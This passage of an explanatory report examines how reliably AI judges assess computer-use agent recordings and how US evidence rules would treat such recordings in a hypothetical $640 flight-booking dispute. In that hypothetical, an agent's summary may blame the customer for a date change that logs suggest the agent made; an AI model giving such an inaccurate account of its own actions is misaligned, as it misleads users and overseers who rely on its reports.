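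The annotators didn't see the scores, so their agreement can't be explained by deference. The percentages aren't directly comparable with the Universal Verifier's, because the five partial successes are 1% of the runs the judge accepted, whereas a false positive rate is a share of the runs that failed. The tasks also came from an environment the researchers had built, where success may be easier to define than on live websites.

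### What newer models still misread

All the judges named so far use models older than the GPT-6 generation. Newer models may judge recordings better, but tests of their visual perception suggest that some of the problem remains.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but on average they were consistently right across a whole group only 85.8% of the time. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

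Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. A judge may therefore misread a quantity on a checkout page and then reason carefully from the wrong number.

Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the exam isn't a random sample of what models find difficult. The five included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading judges on AgentHorizon's harder pairings. The questions are also separate puzzles, whereas a judge reading a long recording can check one screenshot against the next.

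Tests of finer visual skills are harder still. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 skills, but no model scored above 45.3% on recognising text. The items were deliberately difficult, so a judge should read an ordinary web page far more reliably.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at visual reasoning tasks. Perception errors caused 53% of the failures, and the most common single cause was missing a decisive visual cue (21%). On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the models that failed did so for the same reason.

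Shared mistakes limit what a company gains by adding more AI judges. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the three best judges improved accuracy by only about one point. For about 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the whole pool was right, but voting didn't show which one. A company that wants a second opinion would probably learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the merchant's record of the order, or from a person who examines the screenshots before seeing the AI's verdict.

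## A disputed purchase: session recordings as evidence in US courts

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a flight for Saturday, 14 November, and ends up with a non-refundable $640 ticket for Sunday the 15th. She wants her money back from the company that provides the agent. The company says she took control of the browser for a minute and picked Sunday herself. Its replay shows Saturday selected on the calendar, then Sunday, and then the payment going through, but it doesn't show whose click changed the date.

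No US court seems to have used a computer-use agent's recording to settle a disputed purchase in a published decision. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025, is about whether Perplexity's shopping agent may use Amazon's site at all, not what the agent did in one session.

The closest decided cases involve people filling in web forms. Companies that phone or text consumers may need to prove that a person agreed on a website to be contacted, and some use recording tools to do so. One of these, LeadiD, is a script that records a page's appearance and labels and what visitors do with its fields, as described in a Northern District of California case. A competing product, ActiveProspect's TrustedForm, includes a session replay, which the company calls a reconstruction and "not an actual video recording" (*TrustedForm and the CA Wiretapping Threat*).

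In August 2026, a federal court in Iowa rejected a record of this kind in *Hoy v. Medicare Health Advisors* and refused to rule for the company without a trial. TCPAWorld's *ANOTHER MISS* (2026) blames the company's lawyers, who neither authenticated the record nor explained why the hearsay rule shouldn't exclude it. It argues that the company would probably have won if they had handled the record better.

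A $640 claim would normally go to a small claims court or an arbitrator, and both tend to apply evidence rules loosely. But most states model their rules on the Federal Rules of Evidence, and a class action over thousands of tickets could reach a federal court.

### Is this the right recording?

To authenticate the replay under Rule 901, the provider must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the provider claims, a recording of this customer's session. An engineer could testify to how the software labels each session and how she retrieved this one. Rule 901(b)(9) also lets the provider authenticate the replay by describing the recording system and showing that it "produces an accurate result".

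*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, found 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discuss this second route. Four involved images of information on a device, such as screenshots. The evidence was admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19. Only two of the parties offering evidence had relied on 901(b)(9). Thirteen opinions mentioned the simpler alternative of a witness with knowledge. In one of them, the Eighth Circuit accepted location data from an Apple AirTag although the witness didn't know how the device worked internally.

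The essay mainly criticizes Rule 901(b)(9) for mixing up authenticity and reliability. A replay can be authentic because it comes from this session, and still be unreliable because, for example, it rebuilt the page wrongly. Some judges, but not all, have required proof of accuracy before accepting that an item is authentic. The customer should probably expect the court to admit the replay, and prepare to argue about how much it proves.

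### Certificates instead of witnesses

The provider may not need to send an engineer to court. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can instead certify in writing that an electronic system generated the record and that the system produces accurate results. The other side must get notice and a chance to challenge the certification.

The certificate has to address accuracy. In *Magee v. Noe*, one of the cases in the essay, a party offered data on a UPS truck's movements. The Mississippi court held that the certificates weren't enough because they didn't cover the accuracy of the process. A provider's certificate that says only "this file comes from our servers" could be inadequate for the same reason.

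Rule 902(14) allows the provider's technician to certify that the copy produced for the court is identical to the stored recording. To do so, the technician confirms that both files have the same hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents.

Neither certificate settles whether the replay is accurate. Under the official note to Rule 902(13), the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, quotes the note in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

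### Pictures, logs and the agent's own account

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement someone made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The rule applies to statements by a person, so it usually doesn't cover purely machine-made output.

The leading example is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). The defendant, charged with re-entering the United States illegally, said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors used a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack on the US side, labelled with the coordinates an agent had recorded during the arrest.

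Judge Kozinski, writing for the Ninth Circuit, treated the satellite image like a photograph, which contains no assertion. The labelled tack amounted to an assertion that those coordinates were at that spot, but the program had placed and labelled it without human intervention. Because no person had made the assertion, it was not hearsay (Justia's *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015)). If someone had placed and labelled the tack by hand, it would have been hearsay. The court left doubts about Google Earth's accuracy to the authentication rules, and the defendant hadn't raised an authentication objection.

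The same reasoning would cover most of a session recording, though different parts need separate treatment.

| Part of the record | What a party wants to prove with it | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of the calendar | That the site displayed Sunday as selected | Not hearsay, since software captured it |
| Automatic click log | That the browser received a click on "15" at 2:06 p.m. | Not hearsay, for the same reason |
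| The customer's request for a Saturday flight | What she told the agent to do | Not hearsay, since an instruction isn't an assertion |
| A support employee's note that the customer admitted taking control | That she took control | The note needs an exception, such as the one for business records; the provider can use her own words against her |
| The agent's summary, "You changed the date to Sunday" | That she changed the date | Unsettled |

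The business-records exception, Rule 803(6), could let in the support employee's note. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event. The business must also keep such records as a regular practice. A judge can still exclude the note if the customer shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. A report that the provider's staff write to defend the lawsuit would be much harder to admit under this exception because it isn't a routine record.

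The agent's summary is harder to classify because it reads like testimony, but no person wrote it. It probably isn't hearsay under the current definition, although it has the weakness the hearsay rule exists to address. In VeriCUA's terms, it is only asserted evidence, but a jury might mistake it for an eyewitness account.

Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Courts could then use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. Furman's committee is more doubtful, because the law's remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and a lawyer can't cross-examine an AI process.

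The summary might instead help the customer if it read "I selected Sunday by mistake". She would want to use it against the provider, as she could use an employee's admission. But the rule on admissions by a party's agents was written for people, and the legal term "agent" doesn't obviously include software.

### Two proposed rules, neither in force

Furman's committee has been drafting Rule 707, a rule for AI evidence. The version it published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence", which many commenters found too broad. In May 2026, the committee narrowed the rule to products of artificial intelligence that would count as expert testimony if they came from a human witness. The party offering them would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony, and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain the system.

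An ordinary screen recording would probably fall outside the revised rule, but the rule might cover an AI judge's verdict. If the provider ran something like the Universal Verifier on the session and offered the verifier's conclusion that the agent had followed instructions, that conclusion would be an opinion that would normally come from an expert. The draft's explanatory note would have a court consider, among other things, what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

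The committee decided in May not to publish the revised rule yet and to consult experts in the autumn. The rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

The customer might also claim that the replay is a deepfake. A working draft of a new Rule 901(c), which the committee has not approved, would first require her to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated the replay with generative AI. The provider would then have to persuade the judge that the replay was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than the current one.

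*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight warning signs that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed adding to the draft's note. Several could easily appear in a genuine replay. For example, the provider might offer an exported video without the native file, or the timestamps might be inconsistent because two machines' clocks were out of sync. Another sign is that the party offering the evidence is known to use generative AI, which is true of every company that sells an AI agent.

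The draft wouldn't help with the likelier problem of a genuine replay that left something out. An omission isn't fabrication, so the customer would have to use the ordinary rules.

The committee sees no need for the deepfake rule at present, because courts have reported few cases. In a survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents (1.6%) had seen someone challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. That figure would not include fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, although nobody has established that AI produced them. The committee learned of the case because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

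Under the existing rules, the customer can't just tell the jury that screenshots are easy to fake. Furman cites a 2019 appeal in which the defence had wanted to demonstrate how to fake a text message. The appeal court upheld the decision to exclude the demonstration because the defence had not tried to connect it to the messages in the case.

### What a hash, a timestamp and a signature prove

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number with 256 binary digits. Changing a single pixel of the recording produces a different number, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so an accidental match is practically impossible. Software can also link the frames of a session:

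hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ followed by frame i)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so removing or changing frame 40 changes every hash from that point on. But the provider could edit the recording and then recalculate the whole chain, so the final hash is useful only if someone else received it before the edit.

A trusted timestamp deals with this. The provider sends the hash, not the recording, to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both. If the service stamped the hash at 2:10 p.m. on 1 October, the day of the purchase, the provider can't have edited the file after the customer complained on 12 October. A hash calculated only after the complaint wouldn't rule out edits made in the 11 days between the purchase and the complaint.

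Signed provenance, such as the industry standard Content Credentials, attaches digitally signed statements about a file's origin and editing history. The signature shows that the holder of a particular key made those statements and that nobody has changed them since. It is most useful when it comes from someone with no stake in the outcome, rather than from a provider vouching for its own recording.

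| Method | What it establishes | What stays open in the flight dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one from which someone first calculated the hash | Whether anyone edited it before that |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed in this form by the stated time | Whether it covers the whole session |
| Signed provenance | The holder of a key attached certain statements to the file | Whether those statements are true |

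All three can work perfectly on a recording that misses the important moment. If capture stopped while the customer had control, the sealed file doesn't show that minute. If the screen showed a different date from the one the browser sent to the airline, the file preserves the wrong date. A jury should treat an unbroken seal as good evidence only that nobody tampered with the recording afterwards.

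### The airline's record

The airline's server holds a better record of the purchase itself. It can show which date the order contained, when the order arrived, and what the airline stored. The airline isn't accused of choosing the date, and neither the customer nor the provider can edit its database. If the replay and the server record disagree about what the airline sold, the server record should normally carry more weight.

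The session recording is much weaker evidence of whether the agent or the customer chose Sunday. Both were using the same browser, so their clicks may have reached the airline as one continuous visit. The best evidence of who made the choice is the provider's log of who had control, preferably one kept by software separate from the agent.

Suppose the control log shows that the customer had control from 2:03 to 2:05, and the click log records the change to Sunday at 2:06. The agent probably made the change, regardless of the account in its summary. But a two-minute clock error would reverse that conclusion. The airline's server log may contain a request that also appears in the provider's network log, and comparing the two times would show the difference between the clocks.

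The airline isn't entirely neutral either. It wants to keep the $640, and it would be at fault if its page had reset the date after an error. Its stored order would show Sunday whether the agent chose that date or the page reset to it, so the replay might be the only evidence of a reset.

### When the provider has the only copy

The customer often can't keep a copy of the replay, and the provider deletes it on a schedule. Under Browserbase's 30-day limit, a recording made on 1 October would be deleted around the end of the month. US cardholders generally have 60 days from the date of a statement to dispute a billing error in writing. If the charge appeared on a statement dated 25 October, the customer could still dispute it in December.

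Deleting the recording on schedule isn't misconduct in itself. In federal litigation, the duty to preserve evidence begins once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit. A vague complaint may not trigger that duty, but a letter that describes the dispute, threatens to sue and asks the provider to keep the session probably would. The provider would then have to suspend deletion. If it rents its browsers from another company, it should also download the recording before that company deletes it.

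The customer should ask for the action log, control log, network log and original screenshots as well as the video, since they may all have different retention periods. She also has to preserve her own evidence, because deleting chats after threatening to sue could destroy screenshots.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies only if a party should have kept the evidence but didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and the evidence can't be restored or replaced from another source. The airline's database could replace the lost evidence of the date in the order, but not the pictures of the minute when the customer had control.

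If the loss harms the customer's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, but no more than necessary. The judge might let the customer present evidence about the deletion, or bar the provider from describing what the replay showed. The judge can impose severe penalties only after finding that the provider intended to deprive the customer of the evidence. These penalties include telling the jury to presume that the recording was unfavourable to the provider, and deciding the case in the customer's favour. Neither would be justified if an employee just forgot to switch off automatic deletion.

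If the provider lost the recording innocently, other evidence of its contents is still admissible. A support employee who watched the replay on 12 October could testify about it from memory. This testimony would be a poor substitute for the recording, given how often people miss changes between screenshots.

### Slow motion and intent

Playback speed can affect what a jury concludes. In *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) showed people real surveillance footage of a killing, or violent tackles in American football, at normal speed or slowed down. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, people who saw the slow version judged the action more intentional, partly because the person seemed to have had more time to act, even when viewers knew how much time had really passed. In four further experiments with 2,737 participants, showing both speeds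 reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) had 88 elite football referees judge recorded fouls at normal speed or in slow motion. Slow motion did not significantly change how accurately they identified fouls, but it led them to choose harsher punishments. Slowing a recording down may therefore be reasonable for establishing what happened but riskier for judging how blameworthy someone was.

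Neither study used screen recordings. The bias would matter most in the flight dispute if the replay showed the customer clicking Sunday. A hurried half-second click could look like a considered choice at quarter speed. Her lawyer could ask the judge to have the jury see it at normal speed, or to exclude the slow version under Rule 403, which allows exclusion when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value. A clip with the pauses cut out raises a different objection, because it hides how long she had to notice the date.

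### The English presumption and the Post Office

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working properly before using its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, which put the burden on defendants to raise a doubt about systems they often couldn't examine.

The British Post Office cases show the harm that relying on faulty computer records can do. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon reported money missing from their branches. Many of them said the figures were wrong but couldn't prove it. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely.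 The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change how criminal courts treat computer records.

The US rules put the initial burden on the party offering the record, which is better for the customer. This protection is limited because a court may accept a certificate, or a witness who knows little about how the system works. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office and Fujitsu held the information that could have exposed the system's faults, and the Court of Appeal found serious failures to investigate and disclose it. The customer's lawyer in the flight dispute should therefore ask for the session replay and the provider's reports of similar errors by the agent and the recorder.
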